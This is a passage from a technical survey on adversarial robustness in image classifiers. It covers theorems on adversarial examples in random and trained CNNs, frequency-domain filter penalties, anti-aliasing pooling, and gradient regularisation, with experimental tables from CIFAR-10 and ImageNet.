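- The proof doesn't cover residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer and which every ResNet has. Average pooling also makes gradients smaller than the theorem predicts.
- Robustness varied widely within Jung and colleagues' catalogue of architectures, although the image size was the same for all of them.
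- It also varies between datasets with images of the same size, such as SVHN and CIFAR-10.

Robustness may differ between datasets because the margin an attack has to overcome depends on how easily the network can tell the classes apart. ImageNet's larger images are a plausible reason its networks are so much less robust than CIFAR-10 networks, although ImageNet also has 100 times as many classes.

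Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and that this gap grew with image size. They suggest that away from the training images, networks tend to return to the gradients they had before training. This may explain why a result about untrained networks remains useful after training.

### Adversarial examples in random CNNs

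A large gradient doesn't prove that an adversarial example is nearby, because the gradient may change before the network's prediction does. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that nearby adversarial examples exist for most CNNs with random initial weights, before any training.

Their networks have a single output, whose sign is the predicted class. Take any fixed input *x* with *d* values between −1 and 1. With probability at least 95% over the choice of weights, one gradient step of bounded ℓ2 length flips the sign, and the bound doesn't depend on *d*. If most values of *x* are not close to zero, the length ‖*x*‖ grows like √*d*, so the step has a length of order

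$$\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt d}.$$

This order of distance is essentially the smallest possible. For example, to flip the output of a random linear classifier, sign(*w*·*x*), an attacker must cancel the part of *x* that lies along *w*. Because *w* is random, that part typically has length ‖*x*‖/√*d*.

The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The output at *x* is at most some constant *a* in absolute value.
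2. The gradient of the output at *x* has at least some constant length *C*.
3. Within a distance of 2*a*/*C* from *x*, the gradient changes by at most *C*/3.

Suppose the output is positive and the attacker follows the gradient downhill for a distance of 2*a*/*C*. The slope is at least 2*C*/3 all the way, so the output falls by at least 4*a*/3. This is more than *a*, so the output becomes negative. A single straight step also works, though the proof is slightly longer.

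The third fact depends on the singular values of the convolution layers, the factors by which a layer stretches or shrinks its input in different directions. If a layer could stretch some small differences enormously, a slight change to the image might completely change the gradient. Daniely and Mehalel show that, with high probability, all the singular values of a random convolution layer lie between two positive constants (0.05 and 30 in their proof), however large the image. The result about adversarial examples requires only the upper limit, which prevents this extreme stretching.

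A convolution reuses the same few weights at every position, so standard results on random matrices are not enough. Daniely and Mehalel use Fourier analysis to split the input into waves of different spatial frequencies. A convolution never mixes frequencies, so they can treat each one separately, as a small random matrix whose size depends on the number of channels (the values stored at each position). The bound has to hold for every frequency at once, and there are as many frequencies as positions, so the theorem requires the number of channels to be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions.

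That condition also applies to the input, and an RGB image has only three channels. With the constants in the proof, a 32 by 32 grid would need roughly 1,500 channels for the guarantee on the gradient to hold with positive probability. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of layers and a limit on how quickly the number of channels grows from layer to layer. The activation must be smooth, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU.

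Their result improves on *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025), whose proof uses rotations. Applying the same rotation to the channel values at every position of an input doesn't change the distribution of a random first layer's output. For activations that satisfy σ(−*z*) = −σ(*z*), the network's output is positive on half of the rotated versions of *x* and negative on the other half. In high dimensions, nearly every point lies close to any set that fills half the space, so *x* almost certainly has a close neighbour with the opposite sign. Daniely extends the argument to ReLU networks of constant depth.

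This earlier theorem allows layers of any width, but it doesn't show how to find the adversarial example. The distance it gives depends on the number of channels, not the total number of input values. For an RGB image, that distance is ‖*x*‖/√3, which is more than half the norm of the image and far from small.

Within its assumptions, the theorem about random weights shows that training usually starts from a network that isn't robust. It doesn't show that trained networks have adversarial examples. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) observe in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that properties of random networks may not hold in trained ones. A random network has learned nothing, so neither of its answers is right or wrong, and its output is small because positive and negative contributions happen to cancel. Training pushes the outputs for training images away from zero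 and might also make the gradients smaller.

### A worked example

Suppose the *d* pixel values of an image have a root mean square of 0.5. Then ‖*x*‖ is 0.5√*d*, so ‖*x*‖/√*d* is 0.5 for any image size. But an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to √*d*/255, which grows with image size.

| Image | Number of values | Length of the image | Length divided by √*d* | Largest ℓ2 change at 1/255 |
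|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Tiny-ImageNet crop, 56 by 56 | 9,408 | 48.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet crop, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 194 | 0.5 | 1.52 |

If the nearest adversarial example were at a distance of 0.5, changing every pixel value by 1/255 would cover less than half that distance on CIFAR-10 and three times that distance on ImageNet. It would cover the distance exactly for images of about 74 by 74 pixels. An attack that changes every value by the same amount can't follow the gradient perfectly, but it loses only about 20% of its effect if the gradient's entries are normally distributed.

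These numbers are only an illustration, because the theorem does not specify the constant in front of ‖*x*‖/√*d*. The constants in the proof are far too loose to use instead. Even for a single layer, they give a distance of about 15,000, while no CIFAR-10 image with values between 0 and 1 has a norm above about 55. Only the scaling is informative. As the number of pixels grows, the distance to the nearest adversarial example stays about the same, while a fixed budget per pixel allows a larger total perturbation.

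### Errors in random noise

The distance to the nearest error is also related to how often a network misclassifies images with random noise added. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of a clean image *x*₀. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the network misclassifies, and let *E* be the set of all inputs it misclassifies.

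For a linear classifier, the boundary of *E* is flat, and noise causes an error only if it pushes the image across that boundary. The part of the noise that points towards the boundary is a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ. If the boundary is at a distance *D*, the error rate is μ = Φ(−*D*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

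$$D = d(x_0,E) = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Ford and colleagues give an example in which a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image when σ = 0.1. The nearest error is then 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is σ√*d*, or 5.54, from the original, which is 24 times as far. A small error rate under easily visible noise therefore implies that a nearly invisible change can also cause an error.

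Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. On one ImageNet picture of a panda, noise of length 31.4 made the network answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at distance 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When the attack allowed any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024, so applying the formula to a single class can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error.

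They also compare the networks with a limit that the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality sets for every classifier. If a classifier's error rate in the noise is μ, and μ is below one half, the median distance from a *noisy* image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A classifier with a flat boundary reaches this limit, and the networks they tested were already close to this limit. To move errors further from noisy images, developers would have to reduce the error rate in noise.

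For clean images, however, the relationship is an experimental finding, not a theorem. It also does not explain why networks make errors in noise. But it does mean that adversarial examples can be this close without a jagged decision boundary, because a nearly flat one would put them at about the same distance.

### Theorems about trained networks

Natural training can find networks with adversarial examples even when robust networks exist. Vardi and colleagues proved this for some datasets, using two-layer ReLU networks trained with gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

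Their simplest example has *d* training points in *d* dimensions. Point *i* has the value √*d* in position *i* and zeros elsewhere. Half of the points belong to a positive class and half to a negative class. Two networks, each with one neuron per training point, classify all of them correctly. Each network's output adds the neurons for positive points and subtracts those for negative points.

In the robust network, neuron *j* computes ReLU(2*x*ⱼ·*x*/*d* − 1). On training point *i*, neuron *i* outputs 1, and every other neuron outputs 0 because its input to ReLU is −1. A small perturbation can't activate those other neurons, so flipping the answer takes a change of length at least √*d*/2.

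In the non-robust network, neuron *j* computes ReLU(*x*ⱼ·*x*/*d*). This network gives the same outputs as the robust one on the training points, but at each point every neuron except one receives an input of exactly zero, so any increase activates it. To flip a positive point, the attacker adds 4/√*d* to each of the *d*/2 positions that belong to negative points. Each negative neuron then contributes −4/*d*, and together they lower the output from 1 to −1. The change has a length of 2√2, or about 2.8, in any dimension. With 3,072 dimensions, the robust network would withstand changes of length up to about 28.

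Gradient flow tends towards the second kind of network because of its implicit bias, a preference among solutions that nobody wrote into the loss. Once gradient flow classifies every training point correctly, earlier theorems show that the direction of the weights converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions of this problem:

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad y_i\,f(x_i;\theta)\ge 1 \text{ for every training point } i,$$

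where the label *y*ᵢ is 1 or −1. The problem asks for the smallest weights that still give each training point an output of at least 1 with the correct sign. For a linear classifier, smaller weights mean a larger distance to the boundary, so this preference helps robustness. In the two-layer example, the non-robust network has the smaller weights.

The general theorem covers *m* training points that are nearly perpendicular to one another, with a fair share in each class. A perturbation of order √(*d*/*m*) flips the network's classification of every training point, although there is a network that only perturbations of order √*d* can fool. The perturbation has the same direction, up to sign, for every point and for every network to which gradient flow might converge. This resembles what happens in practice, where one perturbation can fool a network on many images and adversarial examples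 often fool several networks.

The theorem applies only to training points, and only when their number is small compared with the dimension *d*. In experiments with up to *d*^1.5 random points, Vardi and colleagues still found a single small perturbation that flipped the classification of at least 92% of the training set. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

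*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed both limits by assuming that the data form *k* clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √*d*. Given enough examples from each cluster, networks trained by gradient flow classify new points almost perfectly. But if both classes contain a fair share of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(*d*/*k*) changes the classification of almost all these points. A network with one neuron per cluster classifies just as well, and only perturbations longer than √*d*/8 can fool it. Around any given point, this robust network responds to the direction of one cluster, while the trained network responds to the directions of all *k*.

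This outcome isn't inevitable given the data. Frei and colleagues note that when the clusters are tight, even the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point, is accurate and fails only under a perturbation of order √*d*. But their theorem is significant only when there are many clusters, because √(*d*/*k*) is otherwise not much smaller than √*d*. It also concerns two-layer networks without convolutions, trained on artificial data that a linear classifier could separate. It therefore shows one way natural training can produce a vulnerable network, but not that CNNs become vulnerable in the same way.

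*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for data that contain both robust and non-robust features. The non-robust features predict the label, but a small perturbation can reverse them. The proof tracks how much weight the network gives to each feature during natural training. The non-robust features dominate throughout, and the trained network fits the data perfectly but isn't robust.

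These results depend on details of the network. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) revisits data made of clusters but replaces ReLU with a polynomial version. With this change, a network is robust if each neuron points at the centre of one cluster, and the size of the perturbation it withstands doesn't shrink as the number of clusters grows. The paper conjectures that gradient flow finds such a network if it starts from small weights and the polynomial's degree is at least three, and its numerical experiments support this. If the conjecture is right, changing only the activation function can make natural training produce robust networks instead of fragile ones.

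## Can control of image frequencies make a CNN natively more robust?

Reducing a CNN's response to fine detail can make it more robust on small images but barely helps on ImageNet. The clearest evidence comes from Lukasik and colleagues, who penalised high frequencies in a network's early filters. This raised ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 10.78% to 29.14%. On full-size ImageNet, accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 0%.

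### Frequencies in images and filters

Spatial frequency measures how quickly pixel values change across an image. A clear sky changes slowly and consists mostly of low frequencies, while fur and grass contain many high ones. A pattern that alternates with every pixel has the highest frequency a pixel grid can hold. The Fourier transform and the closely related discrete cosine transform (DCT) express an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. In natural photographs, the low frequencies carry most of the energy.

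A convolution filter also favours some frequencies over others. A 3 by 3 filter with nine equal weights averages the pixels under it, which keeps broad shading and suppresses fine detail. A filter whose neighbouring weights have opposite signs does the reverse.

Lukasik and colleagues examined the filters of two naturally trained ImageNet networks, EfficientNet-B0 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. The early layers used all frequencies about equally or relied more on high ones, while the deep layers relied more on low ones. They then trained EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training shifted the filters of the first layers towards low frequencies early in training but made no clear difference in the deeper layers. This suggested that penalising high frequencies in the early layers might produce some of the same robustness without training on attacks.

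The observation is only a correlation, and it has exceptions. Lukasik and colleagues note that networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks often learn thresholding filters in their first layer, which are hardly smooth. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) gives another reason for doubt in its study of ConvMixer, a CNN that combines information across positions and across channels in separate steps. The learned spatial filters were already smooth, yet the network was less robust with them than with random filters kept fixed during training. Smoothing the random filters made the network much more robust without reducing clean accuracy. Smoothness can therefore help, but something else must have made the network with learned filters fragile.

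### How the penalty works

The method starts by writing each filter as a sum of fixed wave patterns. For a filter with *k* by *k* weights, the DCT-II pattern with vertical frequency *i* and horizontal frequency *j* has the value

$$V_{i,j,m,n}=\cos\!\Big[\frac{\pi i}{k}\big(m+\tfrac12\big)\Big]\cos\!\Big[\frac{\pi j}{k}\big(n+\tfrac12\big)\Big]$$

in row *m* and column *n*, before scaling so that its absolute values sum to one. A 3 by 3 filter has nine such patterns. Each is a product of two of these vectors, one running down the filter and one across it:

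$$a_0=\big(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\big),\qquad a_1=\big(\tfrac12,0,-\tfrac12\big),\qquad a_2=\big(\tfrac14,-\tfrac12,\tfrac14\big).$$

The filter is then *W* = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ*V*ᵢⱼ, and training adjusts the nine coefficients *C* instead of the nine weights. This form can still represent any 3 by 3 filter.

Lukasik and colleagues implemented this in two ways. *Weight decomposition* adds up the patterns, weighted by their coefficients, to get an ordinary filter and applies that filter to the input. *Signal decomposition* applies each of the nine patterns to the input and then adds up the results, weighted in the same way. Convolution is linear, so both compute the same function, but training can lead them to different solutions. Signal decomposition usually gave slightly better results on CIFAR-10, but it is much slower. For ResNet-20, it processed 28,000 images per second, compared with 124,300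 for weight decomposition and 128,000 for the plain network.

The penalty for one layer has two terms:

$$R(C)=w\,\lVert C_{\text{high}}\rVert_2+\max\big(\lVert C_{\text{next}}\rVert_2-\lVert C_{00}\rVert_2,\;0\big).$$

For a 3 by 3 filter, *C*_high contains the five coefficients with a 2 in either index. The published formula is ambiguous here, but this reading matches the description of the penalty as independent of orientation. The factor *w* gives the *C*_high term extra weight. *C*_next contains *C*₀₁, *C*₁₀ and *C*₁₁, so the second term applies only when these outweigh the lowest frequency, *C*₀₀. Each norm is taken over all the filters in a layer, so a single filter may still favour high frequencies if others compensate.

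Training minimises the usual loss plus λ times the sum of these penalties over the first third of the layers. Lukasik and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.01 to 0.1.

### One filter, worked through

Take a filter that detects thin vertical lines:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}=3V_{00}-4V_{02}.$$

The first pattern contributes 1/3 to every weight. The second contributes −1/3 to the outer columns and 2/3 to the middle one. If this were the layer's only filter, the first term of the penalty would be 4*w* and the second would be zero.

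Suppose training halves the high-frequency coefficient, from −4 to −2. Every row of the filter changes from (0, 1, 0) to (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), and the penalty falls to 2*w*. The filter still responds most to its middle column, but it now blurs the image slightly.

Suppose an attacker adds one-pixel-wide vertical stripes, with +ε in the middle column and −ε on either side. The original filter's output rises by 3ε, but the new filter's output rises by only ε. The attacker can still raise the new filter's output by 3ε by brightening all nine pixels by ε. In this example, the penalty changes which attack works best, but not how much the best attack raises the output.

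Controlling image frequencies might still make a whole network more robust, because natural images contain so little energy at high frequencies. To use such faint detail, a network has to amplify it, and it amplifies an attacker's changes at those frequencies just as much. Low-frequency content is much stronger, so a change of 1/255 is small by comparison. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments below don't test it directly.

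### Results at a budget of 1/255

The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of plain networks and networks trained with the penalty. The penalised networks use signal decomposition, except for ConvNeXt-Tiny, which uses weight decomposition. The ImageNet rows show accuracy under PGD, and all other rows show accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Network | Clean, plain | Clean, penalty | Attacked, plain | Attacked, penalty |
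|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 91.29 | 90.54 | 10.78 | 29.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 94.29 | 93.09 | 37.49 | 44.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | EfficientNet-B0 | 90.38 | 89.18 | 45.51 | 53.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 60.41 | 58.19 | 1.17 | 5.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-9 | 75.80 | 75.27 | 10.13 | 18.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | EfficientNet-B0 | 62.09 | 60.49 | 18.76 | 25.42 |
| SVHN | ResNet-20 | 96.31 | 96.34 | 69.81 | 73.03 |
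| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-9 | 53.20 | 51.22 | 9.57 | 10.39 |
| ImageNet (PGD) | EfficientNet-B0 | 75.44 | 74.42 | 2.32 | 5.33 |
| ImageNet (PGD) | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 81.32 | 79.25 | 3.93 | 4.22 |

The largest gain, 18.36 points, is on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, which was initially the least robust of the three networks. This is far larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was about one point. The gain also doesn't look like gradient masking, which would typically help most against the weaker attacks. The penalty instead raised ResNet-20's accuracy by 2.6 points under FGSM, 13.5 under PGD and 18.4 under AutoAttack.

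Lukasik and colleagues report the best of the settings they tried, so their results look slightly better than those a typical setting would give. This matters little for ResNet-20, where even the worst setting reached 25.00%.

The ImageNet results are much weaker. EfficientNet-B0 gained three points under PGD, but none of these networks withstood AutoAttack. The penalty may have moved adversarial examples slightly further from the images, but not beyond 1/255.

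### Which part of the penalty matters

The best evidence that frequency matters is that reversing the penalty reduces robustness. When Lukasik and colleagues penalised low frequencies instead of high ones, ResNet-20's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 10.78% to 6.22%, and to 3.29% with a stronger penalty, while its clean accuracy stayed above 90%. Penalising weights in general therefore can't explain the robustness gain.

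Most of the benefit comes from the direct penalty on high frequencies, and the term that keeps the lowest frequency dominant contributes little. Removing that term lowered ResNet-20's score from 29.14% to 27.35% with signal decomposition at λ = 0.01, but made almost no difference with weight decomposition. A version that only ranked the frequencies by size, without suppressing the highest ones, barely changed EfficientNet-B0's accuracy under PGD.

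The first layers matter most for robustness. With weight decomposition, penalising only the first three layers of ResNet-20 raised its AutoAttack score to 22.82%, and penalising the first third of the network raised it to 26.79%. Penalising all layers gave 26.19% and lowered clean accuracy by another point.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) warn in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that later layers can, in principle, cancel out smoothing in earlier filters. Lukasik and colleagues saw signs of this in ResNet-20, where the feature maps shifted towards lower frequencies in the penalised layers but slightly towards higher frequencies in later ones.

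### Effects on common corruptions

The penalty raised ResNet-20's average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 67.96% to 74.14%, but not for every kind of damage. At the highest severity, the results with signal decomposition were as follows:

| Corruption | Plain | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 38.11 | 80.04 |
| Gaussian blur | 35.35 | 57.60 |
| Frost | 50.60 | 69.51 |
| Gaussian noise | 23.77 | 31.95 |
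| Brightness | 85.54 | 85.17 |
| Contrast | 26.18 | 22.10 |
| Impulse noise | 32.01 | 25.09 |

The penalised network is more robust to blur and pixelation because both destroy fine detail, which it relies on less. Impulse noise sets individual pixels to extreme values and spreads its energy over all frequencies, so a preference for low frequencies gives little protection.

The ImageNet results were mixed too. On ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, the penalty lowered EfficientNet-B0's error from 54.54% to 51.12% but raised ConvNeXt-Tiny's from 41.92% to 44.31%. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt's larger 7 by 7 filters may need different settings. With the penalty, both networks relied more on shape in the cue-conflict test.

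A similar method had a much smaller effect. Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, passed each image and a blurred copy through the first three convolution layers of a ResNet-18 and penalised differences between the outputs. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 68.33% to 68.60%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.82% to 84.23%. Accuracy rose by about two points on blurred images and fell by about two on noisy ones, with the largest loss again on impulse noise. Ranabhat and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks.

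### Aliasing in downsampling layers

High frequencies can also cause trouble when a CNN shrinks its feature maps. Suppose an attacker adds this pattern to a row of values:

$$+\varepsilon,\;-\varepsilon,\;+\varepsilon,\;-\varepsilon,\;+\varepsilon,\;-\varepsilon.$$

A layer that keeps every second value turns this into +ε, +ε, +ε, so the finest possible pattern becomes a uniform change in brightness. If the layer had started one position later, the change would have had the opposite sign. This error is called aliasing. A grid with half as many points can represent only the lower half of the original frequencies, so anything higher shows up as a false low frequency.

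The usual remedy is to blur before downsampling. In this example, averaging each value with its neighbour gives zero, so the pattern disappears. Blur pooling uses a fixed blur, adaptive blur pooling learns one, and wavelet pooling keeps the low-frequency part of a wavelet transform. All three reduce aliasing, but a finite blur filter can't remove it completely.

Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, removed it exactly. Their method, FLC pooling, takes the Fourier transform *F* of a feature map and keeps only the frequencies that the smaller map can hold:

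$$F_d(k,l)=F(k,l)\quad\text{for } |k|,|l|<\tfrac14,$$

where frequency is measured in cycles per position. The inverse transform then gives a map with half the height and width. There are no settings to tune.

Removing aliasing with FLC pooling made little difference to native robustness. It raised a PreAct-ResNet-18's CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 7.15% to 10.00%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.08% to 94.66%. Grabinski and colleagues call these changes marginal and conclude that better downsampling has to be combined with adversarial training.

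On ResNet-20, Lukasik and colleagues compared several pooling methods with their own penalty. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent and speed in thousands of images per second.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10-C | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 91.29 | 10.78 | 67.96 | 128.0 |
| FLC pooling | 91.52 | 8.48 | 68.75 | 82.7 |
| Wavelet pooling | 89.89 | 13.78 | 67.40 | 103.0 |
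| Blur pooling | 89.89 | 15.58 | 66.73 | 113.0 |
| Adaptive blur pooling | 89.48 | 18.22 | 67.17 | 34.4 |
| Penalty, weight decomposition | 89.86 | 26.79 | 74.04 | 124.3 |
| Penalty, signal decomposition | 90.54 | 29.14 | 74.14 | 28.0 |

FLC pooling is the only method in the table that removes aliasing completely, yet it scores lowest under AutoAttack, so aliasing can't be the main cause of this network's vulnerability. The blurring methods do better, perhaps because they weaken high frequencies that the smaller feature map could still represent, while FLC pooling keeps those frequencies at full strength.

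Combining FLC pooling with the penalty didn't reliably help either. It raised ResNet-9's AutoAttack score from 44.80% to 46.08%, which is within the variation between runs, but lowered EfficientNet-B0's from 53.50% to 50.31%.

### ASAP and the gap between FGSM and APGD

FLC pooling has a side effect. Cutting off frequencies abruptly produces ripples near sharp edges, because a rectangular cut-off in the frequency domain corresponds to an endless, slowly fading wave in the image. Grabinski and colleagues designed aliasing and spectral artifact-free pooling (ASAP) to avoid this. Before cropping, ASAP multiplies the frequencies by a Hamming window:

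$$H(n)=\alpha-(1-\alpha)\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi n}{N}\Big),\qquad \alpha=\tfrac{25}{46}.$$

The low frequencies are in the middle of the window, where *H* is 1. *H* falls smoothly to 4/46, or about 0.09, at the ends. If the window covers the whole spectrum, *H* is still 0.54 where the crop begins, so the window softens the cut-off but doesn't eliminate it.

On ImageNet, ASAP improved the FGSM scores dramatically and the APGD scores hardly at all. The attacks had a budget of 1/255.

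| ResNet-50 | Clean | FGSM | APGD | ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard downsampling | 75.85 | 36.00 | 0.07 | 40.80 |
| FLC pooling | 77.13 | 59.05 | 0.53 | 50.51 |
| ASAP | 77.12 | 57.72 | 0.67 | 50.76 |

With ASAP, FGSM failed on well over half of the test images, but APGD fooled the network on almost 99% of those. The 22-point gain under FGSM therefore shows only that the network became harder to attack in one step. The real gain in robustness could be at most about 0.6 points, or roughly 300 validation images.

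Even that small gain may not come from the pooling. The standard networks used PyTorch's published weights, while Grabinski and colleagues trained the FLC and ASAP networks themselves, once each. Differences in training could have affected the results, including the large gain on ImageNet-C. The comparison between FLC pooling and ASAP is fairer, and it shows almost no benefit from the Hamming window.

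On CIFAR-10, ASAP raised ResNet-18's accuracy under APGD from 72.49% to 75.06% but lowered PreAct-ResNet-18's from 68.75% to 67.98%. These experiments have unusually high baselines and no stated budget. By comparison, the naturally trained PreAct-ResNet-18 in the FLC paper kept only 7.15% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 1/255. The training settings may have differed, but a gap this large makes it more likely that the ASAP experiments used a smaller budget.

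### Are adversarial attacks high-frequency?

Most of these methods assume that attacks rely on high frequencies, which is partly true for CIFAR-10 but not in general. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that attacks on a naturally trained network contained more high-frequency energy than natural images do, but also that removing high frequencies from the input didn't make a network robust, because an attacker can also find errors by searching low frequencies.

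In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues argued that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset, and differ sharply between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and those trained on datasets derived from ImageNet. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that they also depend on the network. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks remained harmful after either their high or their low frequencies were filtered out. Naturally trained networks use both to make predictions, so an attacker can exploit both.

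Krishnamachari and colleagues argue that an attack that follows the gradient contains the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. They measured that sensitivity by taking the Fourier transform of the gradient. CIFAR-10 networks were most sensitive to high frequencies, SVHN networks to low ones, and most ImageNet networks to intermediate ones.

This helps explain why a penalty on high frequencies works better on some datasets than on others. Lukasik and colleagues found smaller gains on SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, where attacks use more low frequencies, than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the attack frequencies also depended on the network. FGSM attacks on the plain networks covered almost the whole spectrum but were strongest at the highest frequencies, while attacks on networks trained with the penalty shifted towards lower ones.

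*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 by swapping frequencies between clean and attacked images. The middle and high frequencies of an attack caused most of the harm to standard networks, while the low and middle frequencies caused most of the harm to robust networks. A survey, *It Is All About Data* (2023), reports that adversarial training and training on noisy images can make networks more vulnerable to low-frequency changes.

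### Why changing the frequency isn't enough

A network can become less sensitive to high frequencies without becoming more robust. The damage from a small ℓ2 attack depends on the length of the loss gradient *g*. Krishnamachari and colleagues prove that the Fourier transform of *g* is the gradient with respect to the image's frequencies. With the usual scaling, this transform preserves length:

$$\lVert g\rVert_2=\lVert \mathcal F(g)\rVert_2.$$

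Shifting the gradient from high to low frequencies without changing its length therefore leaves the network just as vulnerable to small ℓ2 attacks. To improve robustness, a method must also shrink the gradient relative to the network's margin. For ℓ∞ attacks, vulnerability depends on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The shift can change this sum, but there is no general reason for it to be smaller at low frequencies.

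Krishnamachari and colleagues built a regulariser that penalises the share of the gradient's energy at unwanted frequencies, not the gradient's total size. A ResNet-50 trained this way to favour low frequencies on CIFAR-10 scored 78.3% on heavily blurred images, compared with 18.6% for a standard network, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 94.9% to 87.1%. They found that attack perturbations shifted towards the frequencies the networks had become sensitive to. Their main experiments measured accuracy on filtered, shuffled and corrupted images, not under attack, so they don't show whether the network became more robust to attacks.

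Lukasik and colleagues penalize the size of the high-frequency coefficients, which could shrink the gradient as well as shift it. But other layers can rescale the signal, so smaller coefficients don't guarantee a smaller gradient. Measuring gradients and margins with and without the penalty would show how much of the gain comes from shrinking the gradient and how much from shifting it.

A test from May 2026 found no benefit from changing the training images instead. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) investigated whether a preference for certain frequencies could explain why CNNs trained with guidance from neural data are more robust. The researchers trained networks on images filtered in several ways. One filter kept the frequency band that people use to recognise objects, and another kept only frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image, which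 leaves little more than blurred blobs. Each filter had a weak and a strong version, with different proportions of filtered images. None of the networks was more robust than the baseline under PGD.

This is consistent with the gains on CIFAR-10, because the two methods work differently. Blurred images contain no high frequencies, so a network doesn't learn from them to ignore an attacker's high-frequency changes. Training on the unfiltered images in the mix may even encourage it to use fine detail. A penalty on the filters directly reduces their response to high frequencies, whether or not the training images contain any.

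## What else raises robustness without adversarial examples in training?

Several methods raise robustness without using adversarial examples in training, and some work on ImageNet, where frequency control failed. One method penalises the network's gradients on ordinary images. A ResNet-50 trained this way kept 30.00% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, while standard ImageNet networks already score zero at a quarter of that budget. Adding noise during training and strictly limiting how fast the output can change as the input changes also help, and both can come with mathematical guarantees. There is less evidence for networks modelled on the visual cortex, and stronger attacks refuted the robustness claims for two other designs.

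### Penalising the gradient on natural images

To first order, an ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient, so the direct remedy is to add that quantity to the training loss. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, minimised

$$0.8\,L(f(x),y)+1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{s}\,\lVert\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\rVert_1,\qquad \varepsilon=\tfrac{4}{255},$$

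on natural ImageNet images. The constant *s* = 0.225 is the standard deviation by which the program divides pixel values before they enter the network, so ε/*s* is the budget on the network's own scale.

Their main experiment used Swin-B, a vision transformer, which compares patches of an image with one another instead of sliding filters across it. The table gives accuracy in percent, with AutoAttack run at three ℓ∞ budgets.

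| Training of Swin-B | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial (3 PGD steps at 4/255) | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

At 1/255 the penalty does almost as well as adversarial training. It lowers clean accuracy by about as much but takes less computation. A training batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 2.94 with adversarial training and 0.75 with natural training.

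The result held under AutoAttack, and accuracy under 100-step PGD fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation budget grew, so the robustness doesn't seem to come from gradient masking.

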